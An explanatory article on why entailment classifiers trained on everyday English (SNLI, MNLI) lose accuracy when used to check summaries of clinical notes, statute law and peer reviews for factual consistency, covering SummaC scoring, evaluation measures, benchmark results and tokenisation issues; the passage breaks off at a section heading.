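# Why general-purpose entailment classifiers misjudge factual consistency in specialised text

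## What does an entailment classifier do when it checks a text against its source?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, which is assumed to be true. An entailment classifier, or NLI model, is a machine-learning model that takes such a pair and outputs one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* means that the premise rules it out, and *neutral* means that the premise leaves it open.

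Computational linguists first built entailment classifiers to measure how well software handles meaning, but the classifiers are also useful for checking texts against their sources. Large language models now write summaries of court judgments, radiology reports and research articles, and some of those summaries contain statements that the original does not support. An entailment classifier is a cheap, automatic way to check for them. The source document is the premise, the summary or answer is the hypothesis, and any label other than entailment is a warning. However, most of the classifiers in use were trained on everyday English, and they are much less reliable on medical, legal and scientific text.

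Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labelled entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the dogs may not be puppies and the premise mentions no stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because a dog cannot run and sit at once. These sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave to the people who wrote the examples for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The instructions told the writers to rely on the premise and on what they knew about the world. Entailment is therefore looser here than logical proof, and covers whatever an ordinary reader would accept as definitely true given the premise. Any ordinary reader knows that dogs are animals, but the background knowledge needed to judge a chest X-ray report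 in the same way is a radiologist's.

### Where the training pairs come from

Bowman and colleagues produced the first very large collection of such pairs, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. The premises are captions of photographs. About 2,500 crowdworkers each saw a caption, without the photo, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This procedure gives equal numbers of the three labels. It also let the writers assume that both sentences in a pair described the same scene, and the labels depend on that assumption. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat.

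For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label independently. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, and all five agreed in 58%. Agreement was weakest on neutral, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Photo captions use a narrow range of English and rarely express time, belief or obligation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI, to cover a wider range, and it became the usual training set for general entailment classifiers. MNLI has about 433,000 pairs, written in the same way, with premises from ten genres. Five genres appear in the training data: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*,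 telephone conversations and travel guides. Five more appear only in the development and test data: face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, the 9/11 Commission's report, non-fiction books on textiles and child development, and popular articles about linguistics.

That is a broad sample of general American English, but Williams and colleagues deliberately avoided genres whose content would be too difficult for untrained annotators. They also removed formulae, bibliographic references and lists. Because the method relies on ordinary people to write the hypotheses, it is poorly suited to specialised texts such as discharge notes or indemnity clauses.

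In the MNLI paper's own tests, a neural model trained on MNLI labelled 72.3% of examples correctly in the five training genres and 72.1% in the five unseen ones, so a change of genre within the collection barely affected accuracy. On SNLI's photo captions, the same model scored 60.7%, while a model of the same design trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. Later models score far higher on both collections, but the gap was an early sign that skill at the task does not transfer easily from one collection to another, even when both contain plain English.

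### From entailment to factual consistency

A text is factually consistent with its source if the source supports everything the text states. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Question Answering and Text Summarization*, Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2021) describe this in NLI terms. The source should entail a correct summary, which must neither invent facts nor contradict the source. The difference between neutral and contradiction rarely matters for this purpose, so they merge them into one "not entailed" class.

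An example in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows why it makes sense to merge contradiction and neutral. A news article reports a magnitude-4.8 earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca, with no immediate reports of injuries. A bad summary places the quake in central Italy and adds that it killed at least seven people. Huang and colleagues class the wrong location as a contradiction and the deaths as neutral, because the article neither supports nor denies them. Another reader might say that "no immediate reports of injuries" does deny them. The summary is inconsistent under either reading, because the article supports neither the location nor the deaths.

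A claim can be true even if the source does not support it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses an article about a London mayoral election that never gives the year. One automatic summary added "2016", and so did the journalist who wrote the human summary. The year is right, but a consistency check should still flag it. Maynez and colleagues think such additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary. Developers of consistency checks are mostly stricter, partly because annotators for the same paper checked summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that over 90% of the information systems had added from outside the article was wrong. Stronger models know more than the summarisers of 2020, so a larger share of what they add is probably true.

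The distinction matters in specialised fields, where a good summary often explains a term that the original leaves unexplained. In 2025, one part of BioLaySumm, a competition in summarising biomedical articles for lay readers, required entrants to bring in outside material such as definitions. The organisers nevertheless scored factuality with two consistency checks (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task on Lay Summarization*). In principle, such checks penalise a summary for including a correct definition that is absent from the article.

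### The check, sentence by sentence

The obvious procedure, giving the classifier the whole source and the whole summary at once, works badly. An off-the-shelf model used this way got 52% of yes-or-no consistency verdicts right, barely better than chance. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) traced the failure to text length, since the training pairs consist of single sentences while a source document may run to hundreds of words. In their example, a classifier given the full texts assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment to a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no basis in the document.

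Their remedy, also named SummaC, became a standard way of turning an entailment classifier into a consistency check. The program first splits the source into M sentences and the summary into N. It then runs the classifier on every pair, with the source sentence as premise and the summary sentence as hypothesis, and keeps the probability of entailment, E<sub>ij</sub>, for source sentence i and summary sentence j. For each summary sentence it takes the highest of these probabilities, which belongs to the source sentence that supports it best. Finally it averages those maxima over the summary:

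$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i} E_{ij}$$

With three source sentences and two summary sentences, the numbers might be these:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Highest | 0.92 | 0.30 |

The score is (0.92 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.61. This average hides the difference between the first summary sentence, which has clear support, and the second, which has none. The problem gets worse as the summary grows. Nine sentences at 0.92 and one at 0.30 would average 0.86, although the summary would still contain an unsupported statement. Readers can find the error in the row of maxima.

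A score of 0.61 also doesn't mean the summary has a 61% chance of being consistent. To get a yes-or-no verdict, the user has to choose a threshold. Laban and colleagues chose a separate one for each of their test collections, using summaries that people had already labelled. A hospital or law firm with no labelled summaries of its own can't choose a threshold this way.

Taking the maximum can also cause errors, because a single stray high probability is enough to pass a summary sentence, and every additional source sentence adds another chance of one. Laban and colleagues therefore also built SummaC-Conv, which sorts the probabilities for each summary sentence into 50 bins and learns from 10,000 artificial examples how much weight to give each bin. A supported summary sentence can also fail if it combines facts from two places in the source, because neither source sentence entails it alone.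 Using blocks of two sentences as premises raised the score only from 74.4% to 74.7%, but the test documents were news articles, and evidence is more widely scattered in long judgments and research papers.

These percentages are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of consistent summaries that the check passes and the share of inconsistent ones that it catches, so guessing gives 50%. SummaC-Conv's 74.4% was five points better than any earlier method on six collections of labelled summaries, and the simple max-then-average version reached 72.1%. Even on news, the check got about a quarter of cases wrong. The training pairs mattered a good deal. SummaC-Conv reached 73.0% with a classifier trained on MNLI, 62.4% with one trained on SNLI, and its best result with MNLI plus VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset. Laban and colleagues attributed SNLI's low score to the difference between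 news and the photo captions SNLI is based on, and they left legal and scholarly text to later work.

Newer checks change the classifier more than the way its scores are combined. AlignScore, as *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) describes it, was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including NLI, and compares each summary sentence with source passages of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then takes each sentence's best score and averages these scores, much as SummaC does. MiniCheck was trained on artificial examples written by GPT-4, each designed to require several facts from several sentences, and it gives a yes-or-no verdict per sentence. For very long sources, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, first retrieve the source sentences most similar to the claim and add their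 neighbours, then take the best scores and average them in the same way.

SummaC scores now appear regularly in work on specialised text. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023), in *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs*, scored summaries of 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments and found averages from 0.57 for a version of ChatGPT to 0.86 for a model further trained on Indian cases. Datta, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization*, still relied on SummaC for English summaries of Indian judgments, as did *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) for biomedical ones. Deroy and colleagues also read many low-scoring sentences and found real errors, including a summary that presented the appellants' lawyers as the appellants. This shows that some of the low scores were justified, but not how many errors were in sentences that the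 classifier had passed.

### How to read the measures

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its verdicts with human labels, and they report the result in several ways. Suppose the sources support 90 of 100 claims, and a useless classifier labels every claim "supported".

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is 90% here, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of labels. The share of consistent summaries ranged from under 7% to over 90% across the six collections that Laban and colleagues used. Always choosing the most common label gives about 36% accuracy on MNLI, whose three classes are roughly equal in size.

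F1 measures performance on one label, in this case "supported". It is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of claims the classifier called supported that were supported) and recall (the fraction of supported claims that it found). The F1 score from guessing depends on how many of the claims are supported. If a fraction r of claims is supported and a guesser randomly says "supported" at that same rate, precision and recall both equal r, and so does F1, as *MoVa* (2025) shows.

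Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The macro-F1 of random guessing varies, but it is at most one divided by the number of labels, which is 0.33 for three labels and 0.50 for two. This is because a guesser's F1 on a label is the harmonic mean of how often the label occurs and how often the guesser picks it. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, and these averages add up to 1 across all the labels.

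AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the classifier's scores instead of its verdicts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between verdicts and true labels. With TP and TN for the correct "supported" and "unsupported" verdicts, and FP and FN for the wrong ones:

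$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, prefer it to accuracy and F1 because it is high only when the counts of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives are all good.

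| Measure | Value for guessing | Useless classifier in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | depends on the mix of labels | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy (two labels) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 for "supported" | depends on the mix of labels | 0.95 |
| Macro-F1 (two labels) | at most 0.50 | 0.47 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0 | 0 (by convention) |

AUROC also doesn't show whether a threshold still works on a new kind of text, because it measures only how well a classifier ranks claims, not the actual values of the scores. If all the scores are lower on the new text, as may happen, a threshold chosen on news will reject claims that the source supports while the AUROC stays high.

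## How much accuracy is lost on specialised text?

Entailment classifiers now do very well on the kind of text they were trained on. Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, a typical example, is Microsoft's DeBERTa language model fine-tuned only on MNLI, and it labels 90% of MNLI's test pairs correctly. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) reports that accuracy on MNLI has now passed 92%, which is better than people do on the same pairs.

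The loss on specialised text is harder to measure. A clean test compares two copies of one model on the same specialised pairs, one copy trained on everyday English and the other on text from the field. Such a comparison exists for clinical notes, but it dates from 2018. In law and science, the scores usually quoted also reflect other difficulties, and some come from models already trained in the field.

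### Clinical notes

Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, introduced MedNLI, a set of 14,049 pairs with premises from patients' medical histories and hypotheses written by doctors. They used it to test direct transfer with three neural models. The simplest, BOW, adds up the word vectors in each sentence and compares the two sums. InferSent reads each sentence in both directions and turns it into a single vector. ESIM also matches individual words in the premise with words in the hypothesis.

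Romanov and Shivade trained each model on SNLI or on one of MNLI's five training genres, and then tested it on 1,422 clinical pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on MedNLI's own training pairs. They published the transfer results as losses against this baseline, and subtracting the losses gives these accuracies:

| Training data | BOW | InferSent | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI (clinical) | 70.2% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
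| SNLI | 48.4% | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| MNLI, fiction | 48.6% | 47.9% | 51.7% |
| MNLI, government | 46.4% | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| MNLI, *Slate* | 47.0% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| MNLI, telephone | 44.5% | 46.2% | 47.5% |
| MNLI, travel | 44.8% | 44.4% | 49.6% |

Direct transfer scored 11 to 18 points above the 33.3% expected from guessing, but 21 to 29 points below clinical training. Even a much simpler classifier trained on clinical pairs, using 35 hand-made features such as word counts and negations, reached 51.9%, a score that only the best transferred model came close to.

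More everyday training data did not help much. SNLI has about seven times as many pairs as a single MNLI genre but was the best source for only one of the three models, InferSent.

Medical text does not account for the whole loss. Williams and colleagues' MNLI model similarly lost 26 points when it moved to SNLI's photo captions, which are plain English. The clinical result is still worse, because the drop began from a lower accuracy. The MNLI model kept about half of its advantage over guessing on photo captions, whereas the models in the clinical test kept between 28% and 46%. The comparison is rough, since one model was trained on all of MNLI and the others on single genres or on SNLI, but it suggests that much of the drop would appear with any change of dataset.

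A text classifier given only the hypotheses reached an F1 of 61.9 on MedNLI, so the doctors' phrasing evidently gives away many of the labels. Unlike a transferred model, a baseline trained on MedNLI can learn these habits of phrasing, so part of the gap between them has nothing to do with understanding clinical text.

All three models predate the large pre-trained language models behind current classifiers. DeBERTa learned from a huge amount of general text, some of it medical, before fine-tuning on MNLI, so it would probably beat 52% on MedNLI. The margin is hard to estimate because published MedNLI scores for newer classifiers usually come from models trained on clinical pairs.

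The closest evidence is indirect. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) built a set of entailment pairs from 2,168 clinical notes in three hospital systems. In early development, they found that older models such as RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that developers often fine-tune for entailment, were consistently less accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Large language models can do well on MedNLI without special training for the test. In *HealMed* (2026), Google's Gemma-3-27B-it labelled 88.67% of English MedNLI examples correctly with no worked examples in its instructions. The same model scored 66.67% on BioNLI, a test based on biomedical research abstracts, so a good score on one medical test is weak evidence about the next. Gemma's score is also a poor guide to how DeBERTa would do, because Gemma is not an entailment classifier trained on MNLI and its training text may have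 included a great deal of medicine.

### Statute law

The usual accuracy figure for law, 66.34%, is correct but does not measure direct transfer. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) cites it as the accuracy of a DeBERTa-large model fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI, and contrasts it with scores above 90% on general benchmarks.

*Summary of the Competition on Legal Information Extraction/Entailment (COLIEE) 2023* (Goebel, Kano and colleagues, 2023) describes an annual competition in processing legal text. In the fourth task, a system receives one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code and a statement from the Japanese bar exam, and answers yes or no to whether the articles entail the statement. A statement can be very close to the law and still be wrong. For example, under one article, the right to cancel a legal act ends if nobody uses it within five years of when the act could be ratified.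 The correct answer is no for a statement that counts the five years from the act itself.

Answering no to all 101 test questions would have got 52 right (51.49%). A University of Alberta team's DeBERTa-large model got 67 right (66.34%). The organisers had supplied 996 earlier questions with answers, and the team fine-tuned its model on legal questions after general training on SNLI and MNLI. Without the legal training, the model would probably have done no better.

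With a sample of only 101, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 75%, so the model was almost certainly better than the all-no baseline, but it is unclear by how much. Scores also varied by exam year. Another entry from the same team got 62% of the 2023 competition's questions right, compared with 75% and 60% on two earlier sets.

Most of the model's errors would let unsupported claims through a consistency check. It accepted 38 of the 49 statements that the law supported, but also 23 of the 52 that the law did not support. Its MCC works out at 0.34.

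The top formal entry in the competition outperformed the classifiers by putting questions to a large language model, with no legal training and no examples, and got 79 right. GPT-4 and other closed systems got as many as 82, but the organisers left those runs out of the official ranking because nobody could reproduce them. Goebel and colleagues also warn that language models may have been trained on very similar exam questions.

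### Peer reviews of scientific papers

The most discouraging results for general classifiers come from *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether software can find false statements in peer reviews, such as a complaint that a paper lacks a comparison it contains. The reviewed paper is the premise, and each sentence of the review is a hypothesis.

Lin and colleagues collected 12,000 papers and 38,063 reviews from NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences. They kept only reviews whose main points agreed with the meta-review, the summary that accompanies the final decision, to reduce the risk that the reviews were already wrong. They then used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a large language model, to insert errors into single sentences, with instructions for 205 types of error, such as swapping the year of a citation. An automatic check discarded any edit that left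 the meaning unchanged.

They tested four ready-made checkers on the result:

- True-NLI is a DeBERTa-v3-large classifier trained on MNLI and four other general datasets.
- The second checker follows a method named seNtLI, which finds relevant evidence in the paper and passes it to an entailment classifier, in this case RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI.
- HHEM-2.1-Open gives a consistency score instead of an entailment label.
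- RefChecker breaks the text into small claims and scores each one with a checker based on AlignScore.

All four checkers worked from passages of the paper selected by a keyword search. Lin and colleagues also chose each checker's threshold using peer-review training data, which is more help than most users could give a checker. The results therefore can't be explained by a badly fitting threshold carried over from news.

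The table gives accuracy and MCC on the reviews from NeurIPS 2024, for whole reviews and for single sentences. "Prompted" models received only instructions, while "fine-tuned" ones were trained further on reviews with inserted errors.

| Checker | Whole review: accuracy | Whole review: MCC | Sentence: accuracy | Sentence: MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| True-NLI | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
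| seNtLI-style | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted, with examples and retrieved passages | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

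On whole reviews, the four ready-made checkers did no better than chance. On single sentences, none of them reached the accuracy of about 67% that a program would get by passing every sentence. That baseline comes from the published precision and recall, which imply that about a third of the test sentences contained an error. The results on ICLR 2024 reviews were almost the same, with an MCC of at most 0.04 on whole reviews and 0.10 for True-NLI on sentences.

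Scientific language explains only part of this failure. Peer reviews are also hard to check because papers are long, and the evidence for one claim may be split between a method section and a table. If the keyword search misses the right passage, even a perfect classifier will give the wrong verdict.

Lin and colleagues tested how much the search affected accuracy only for the prompted Qwen3-32B. With worked examples in its prompt, the model reached an MCC of 0.59 on sentences when given the full paper, 0.61 with the passages from the keyword search and 0.60 with ideal evidence, so poor retrieval did not limit its accuracy. Retrieval may still have limited the four ready-made checkers, which can't handle a long paper as a large language model can.

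Reviews also contain many opinions. No paper entails "the writing is hard to follow", so an entailment classifier will tend to label such a sentence neutral and raise a false alarm. Lin and colleagues found that general checkers often confuse legitimate criticism with unsupported claims. This problem has little to do with technical vocabulary, since opinions in a review of a cookery book would cause it too.

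Mistakes on single sentences add up when a checker judges a whole review. The average review in the collection has 27 sentences. If a checker flags a review whenever one sentence fails, and wrongly fails 5% of correct sentences, it will flag about three-quarters of the reviews that contain no error. GPT-5.2 showed this pattern. It caught 89% of the reviews with inserted errors, but only 55% of the reviews it flagged had one.

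Fine-tuning on reviews with inserted errors made a very large difference, letting Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin. Some of that gain could come from learning the habits of the model that wrote the errors. To check, Lin and colleagues had two other models insert errors into the test reviews, and the F1 of their best detector fell by at most two points. A detector trained on reviews from one conference also did nearly as well on the other. But the errors in all these tests came from the same list of types, so the tests don't show how well the detectors would find mistakes that reviewers make on their own.

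Fine-tuning also helped with two harder tasks, naming the type of error and marking the words that contain it. When classifying errors in single sentences into nine broad types, the best prompted model reached a macro-F1 of 0.33 and the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B reached 0.82. Prompted models often recognised a wrong number but almost never an exaggeration. For marking the wrong words, GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.58 and the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B 0.91.

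In the most useful test, two experts read 1,161 genuine NeurIPS 2024 reviews against the papers and found 20 real errors. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, trained this time only on ICLR reviews, caught all 20 but also flagged 252 reviews that had no errors. Its MCC on these reviews works out at 0.24, compared with 0.72 on NeurIPS reviews with inserted errors. Nearly all of that drop is because real errors are rare. The 22% false-alarm rate would be tolerable if half the reviews contained an error, but fewer than one in fifty did.

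Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic with no such training, caught 17 of the 20 errors and wrongly flagged only about three reviews. For someone who has to read every flagged review, that is far better than the fine-tuned model's result. With only 20 errors, the difference between catching 17 and catching 20 may be due to chance.

A separate check of 200 flagged cases from a larger set of real reviews confirmed only 11 errors. Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper to criticise it.

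HalluPeer covers only computer science, so results may differ in chemistry or history, where papers and reviews look quite different. The range of fields in the training data also seems to matter. *MSciNLI* (2024) found that a RoBERTa model trained on a varied set of scientific pairs transferred substantially better to MNLI, and to another science dataset, than one trained on a narrower set.

### A better result on medical answers

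Some general-purpose classifiers have done well on specialised text. In a 2025 test, DeBERTa models of three sizes, trained on MNLI, agreed with hand labels on 79%, 85% and 89% of 100 medical answer pairs. These scores are close to the 90% that such models reach on MNLI.

The type of text may explain much of this. Answers to medical questions usually consist of full sentences, whereas MedNLI's premises include notes such as "h/o DKA x 6", meaning a history of six episodes of a diabetic emergency. Answers are also usually shorter than research papers. A classifier can therefore show good agreement on answers and still perform poorly on clinical records.

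With only a hundred pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 70% to 86%, 77% to 91% and 81% to 94%, so the test can't reliably rank the three sizes. Agreement, like accuracy, is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of labels.

### Which comparisons are fair?

| Domain | Model and training | Test size | Result | Chance or baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday English | DeBERTa-v3-base, MNLI | about 9,800 pairs | 90% accuracy | about 36% |
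| Clinical notes | Three 2018 models, SNLI or one MNLI genre | 1,422 pairs | 44–52% accuracy | 33% |
| Clinical notes | The same three models, clinical pairs | 1,422 pairs | 70–74% accuracy | 33% |
| Statute law | DeBERTa-large, SNLI and MNLI, then legal questions | 101 questions | 66% accuracy | 51% |
| Peer reviews, whole | Four ready-made checkers | drawn from 3,923 reviews | MCC 0.02 to 0.03 | 0 |
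| Peer reviews, by sentence | Four ready-made checkers | drawn from 105,118 sentences | MCC −0.01 to 0.26 | 0 |
| Medical answers | DeBERTa in three sizes, MNLI | 100 pairs | 79–89% agreement | depends on the labels |

Only the two clinical rows isolate the effect of training data, because both use the same models and the same test. They support an estimated loss of 21 to 29 points for models of that generation.

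The 66% accuracy on bar exam questions about statute law and the 90% on MNLI are not directly comparable, because the legal test has two possible answers and MNLI has three. One way to adjust is to measure how far each model gets from the baseline towards a perfect score. DeBERTa covers about 84% of that distance on MNLI, and the legal entry covers about 31% on the bar exam questions. By this measure, the gap is larger than the difference in raw accuracy, although the two tests also differ in difficulty and the legal one is very small.

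The peer-review scores can't show how much accuracy is lost on specialised text, because nobody ran the same checkers on equally long and opinionated reviews of non-technical writing. They do show that these four checkers are not usable on peer reviews without modification.

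## Why do technical terms defeat these classifiers, and what else goes wrong?

Technical terms cause errors because some are so rare that a classifier has learned little about them, and many stand for facts that the text never spells out. Entailment classifiers also rely on shortcuts such as counting shared words, and they are trained on pairs of texts much shorter than real documents. The labels in those pairs rest on an assumption that often fails when a claim is compared with one sentence from a long source. These other causes probably account for more of the lost accuracy than technical terms do, although the published tests don't separate them cleanly.

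### Words in fragments

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed list. The list for BERT, the 2018 Google model on which many entailment classifiers are based, has about 30,000 entries. It contains common words and common parts of words, so the tokeniser keeps "hospital" whole but splits rarer words into several pieces.

*CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) reports that BERT's tokeniser splits "paracetamol" into para-ce-tam-ol and "choledocholithiasis" (gallstones in the bile duct) into cho-led-och-oli-thi-asi-s. A vocabulary built from medical text keeps "paracetamol" whole and splits the longer word only once, into choledoch-olithiasis. In the paper's sample of medical text, about 13% of word occurrences were split with BERT's vocabulary but kept whole with the medical one.

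Each piece has its own vector, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. The vector for "tam" reflects every word in which that piece occurred, so it carries almost no information about painkillers. The model has to build the meaning of "paracetamol" from the sequence of four pieces, which it can do only if that sequence appeared often enough in its training data. This is one argument for giving medical models their own vocabulary. *Pre-training technique to localize medical BERT and enhance biomedical BERT* (2020) makes this argument using the example of "appendicitis", which BERT splits into app-end-ici-tis.

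If word fragments were the main problem, removing them should help a lot. El Boukkouri and colleagues tested this with a version of BERT that builds one vector for each whole word from its characters. They fine-tuned both this version and the original on MedNLI, the set of clinical pairs. The table gives the median accuracy of ten runs.

| Pre-training text | Word pieces | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
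| General | 77.67% | 78.09% |
| General, then medical | 84.25% | 84.95% |

Using whole words added 0.4 to 0.7 points. Medical pre-training added 6.6 points to the ordinary BERT, which kept its general word list. So a model can learn what a string of word fragments means if it sees enough medical text.

Some of the 6.6 points may come from familiarity. The medical text included hospital notes from MIMIC-III, the database from which Romanov and Shivade took MedNLI's premises, so the model may have already seen the test premises, though without their labels. Nam, Yoon and Jung (2019), in *Surf at MEDIQA 2019*, found that BioBERT, a version of BERT with extra pre-training on biomedical research articles, beat plain BERT on MedNLI by only about 1.5 points (79.0% against 77.5%).

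In *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023) tested whether a better tokeniser improves a biomedical model. Many medical words consist of meaningful Greek and Latin parts, such as "nephro" for kidney and "pathy" for disease, but BERT splits "nephropathy" into ne-ph-rop-athy. Their new tokeniser split words into their meaningful parts far more accurately than the one in PubMedBERT, a leading biomedical model (an F1 of 48.5 against 19.2). They pre-trained two otherwise identical models, one with each tokeniser, and found no consistent difference in how well the models picked out medical terms or matched them to database entries.

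PubMedBERT's tokeniser splits "neuromodulation" badly, into "neuromod" and "ulation". Judged by the vectors of these pieces alone, the word's nearest neighbours include "immunomodulation", which ends in the same piece but concerns the immune system. In the model's final output, the neighbours include "neuroexcitation" and "neuroregulation", so the later layers had largely corrected for the bad split.

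Both of those models had trained on billions of words of medical text, and neither was tested on entailment. A classifier that has seen little medical text has had less chance to learn to compensate for fragmented words, so fragments may hurt it more. Misspellings, which are common in clinical notes, make the problem worse. When El Boukkouri and colleagues misspelled 40% of the words in MedNLI's test pairs, the whole-word model's lead grew from less than one point to about five.

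### Facts that the text leaves out

In one MedNLI example, the premise is that a patient's ALT, AST and lactate were elevated, and the hypothesis is that the patient has abnormal "lfts". The correct label is entailment, but a reader can't see why without knowing that ALT and AST are liver enzymes and that LFTs are liver function tests.

Romanov and Shivade published ten typical errors that most of their models made on such pairs. These six show the range:

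| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Models' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No CP or fevers." | "Patient has no angina" | entailment | neutral |
| "WBC 12, Hct 41." | "WBC slightly elevated" | entailment | contradiction |
| "Received GI cocktail for h/o GERD, esophageal spasm" | "Received a proton pump inhibitor" | neutral | entailment |
| "Head CT was negative for bleed." | "The patient has intracranial hemorrhage" | contradiction | neutral |
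| "The infant emerged with spontaneous cry." | "The infant was still born." | contradiction | entailment |
| "No known sick contacts" | "No recent travel" | neutral | entailment |

For the first pair, a classifier needs to have learned that "CP" is chest pain and that angina is a kind of chest pain. For the second, it needs the normal range for white blood cells, which ends at about 11 (in thousands per microlitre), so 12 is slightly high. Romanov and Shivade think models are very unlikely to learn such a rule unless the same number turns up several times in training. The "GI cocktail" in the third pair is a heartburn remedy, usually an antacid mixed with a local anaesthetic. A proton pump inhibitor also treats heartburn but is a different drug.

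The last two pairs contain no term that a lay reader would have to look up. Judging them requires knowing that a baby that cries at birth is alive, and that avoiding sick people is different from staying at home. Some failures on clinical text are therefore failures to understand plain English. The ten errors don't show how common each kind is, because Romanov and Shivade chose them to illustrate categories.

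These models made these errors even after training on more than 11,000 clinical pairs. But they date from 2018, and newer models trained on far more medical text probably make fewer.

Two teams tested whether abbreviations were the obstacle by writing them out in full. Nam and colleagues expanded them using an online medical dictionary and retrained their models on the expanded text. Accuracy on MedNLI changed by −0.4 and +2.0 points for two versions of BERT, and by +0.9 and −0.8 points for two versions of BioBERT. With 1,422 test pairs, changes of this size could easily be due to chance. In *Dr.Quad at MEDIQA 2019*, Bannihatti Kumar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) used a list of 1,373 expansions with an older model, InferSent, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 79.1%.

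This evidence is weaker than it looks because a dictionary can pick the wrong expansion. "PT", for example, may stand for patient, physical therapy or prothrombin time. The models had also been trained on clinical pairs, so they may already have learned the common abbreviations. A classifier trained only on MNLI might gain more from expanding them.

Even when every abbreviation is expanded correctly, many inferences still require medical knowledge. In one error that Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues list, the premise has every word written out in full and reports treatment with magnesium sulfate, labetalol, hydralazine, bed rest and betamethasone. The hypothesis is that the patient is pregnant. The correct label is entailment, but their model answered neutral. A doctor recognises the combination because magnesium sulfate prevents seizures in pre-eclampsia, labetalol and hydralazine lower blood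 pressure, and betamethasone speeds up the development of a baby's lungs before an early birth.

People without specialist knowledge also do worse. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports a comparison from the *MSciNLI* work on computer-science papers. Experts reached an F1 of 89.3 on a sample of the pairs and non-experts reached 79.8, while the best fine-tuned classifier reached 77.2 on the whole test. Expertise therefore added about ten points for people who could already read English well, and the classifier's gap to the experts was only slightly larger, at about twelve points.

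### How far apart the concepts are

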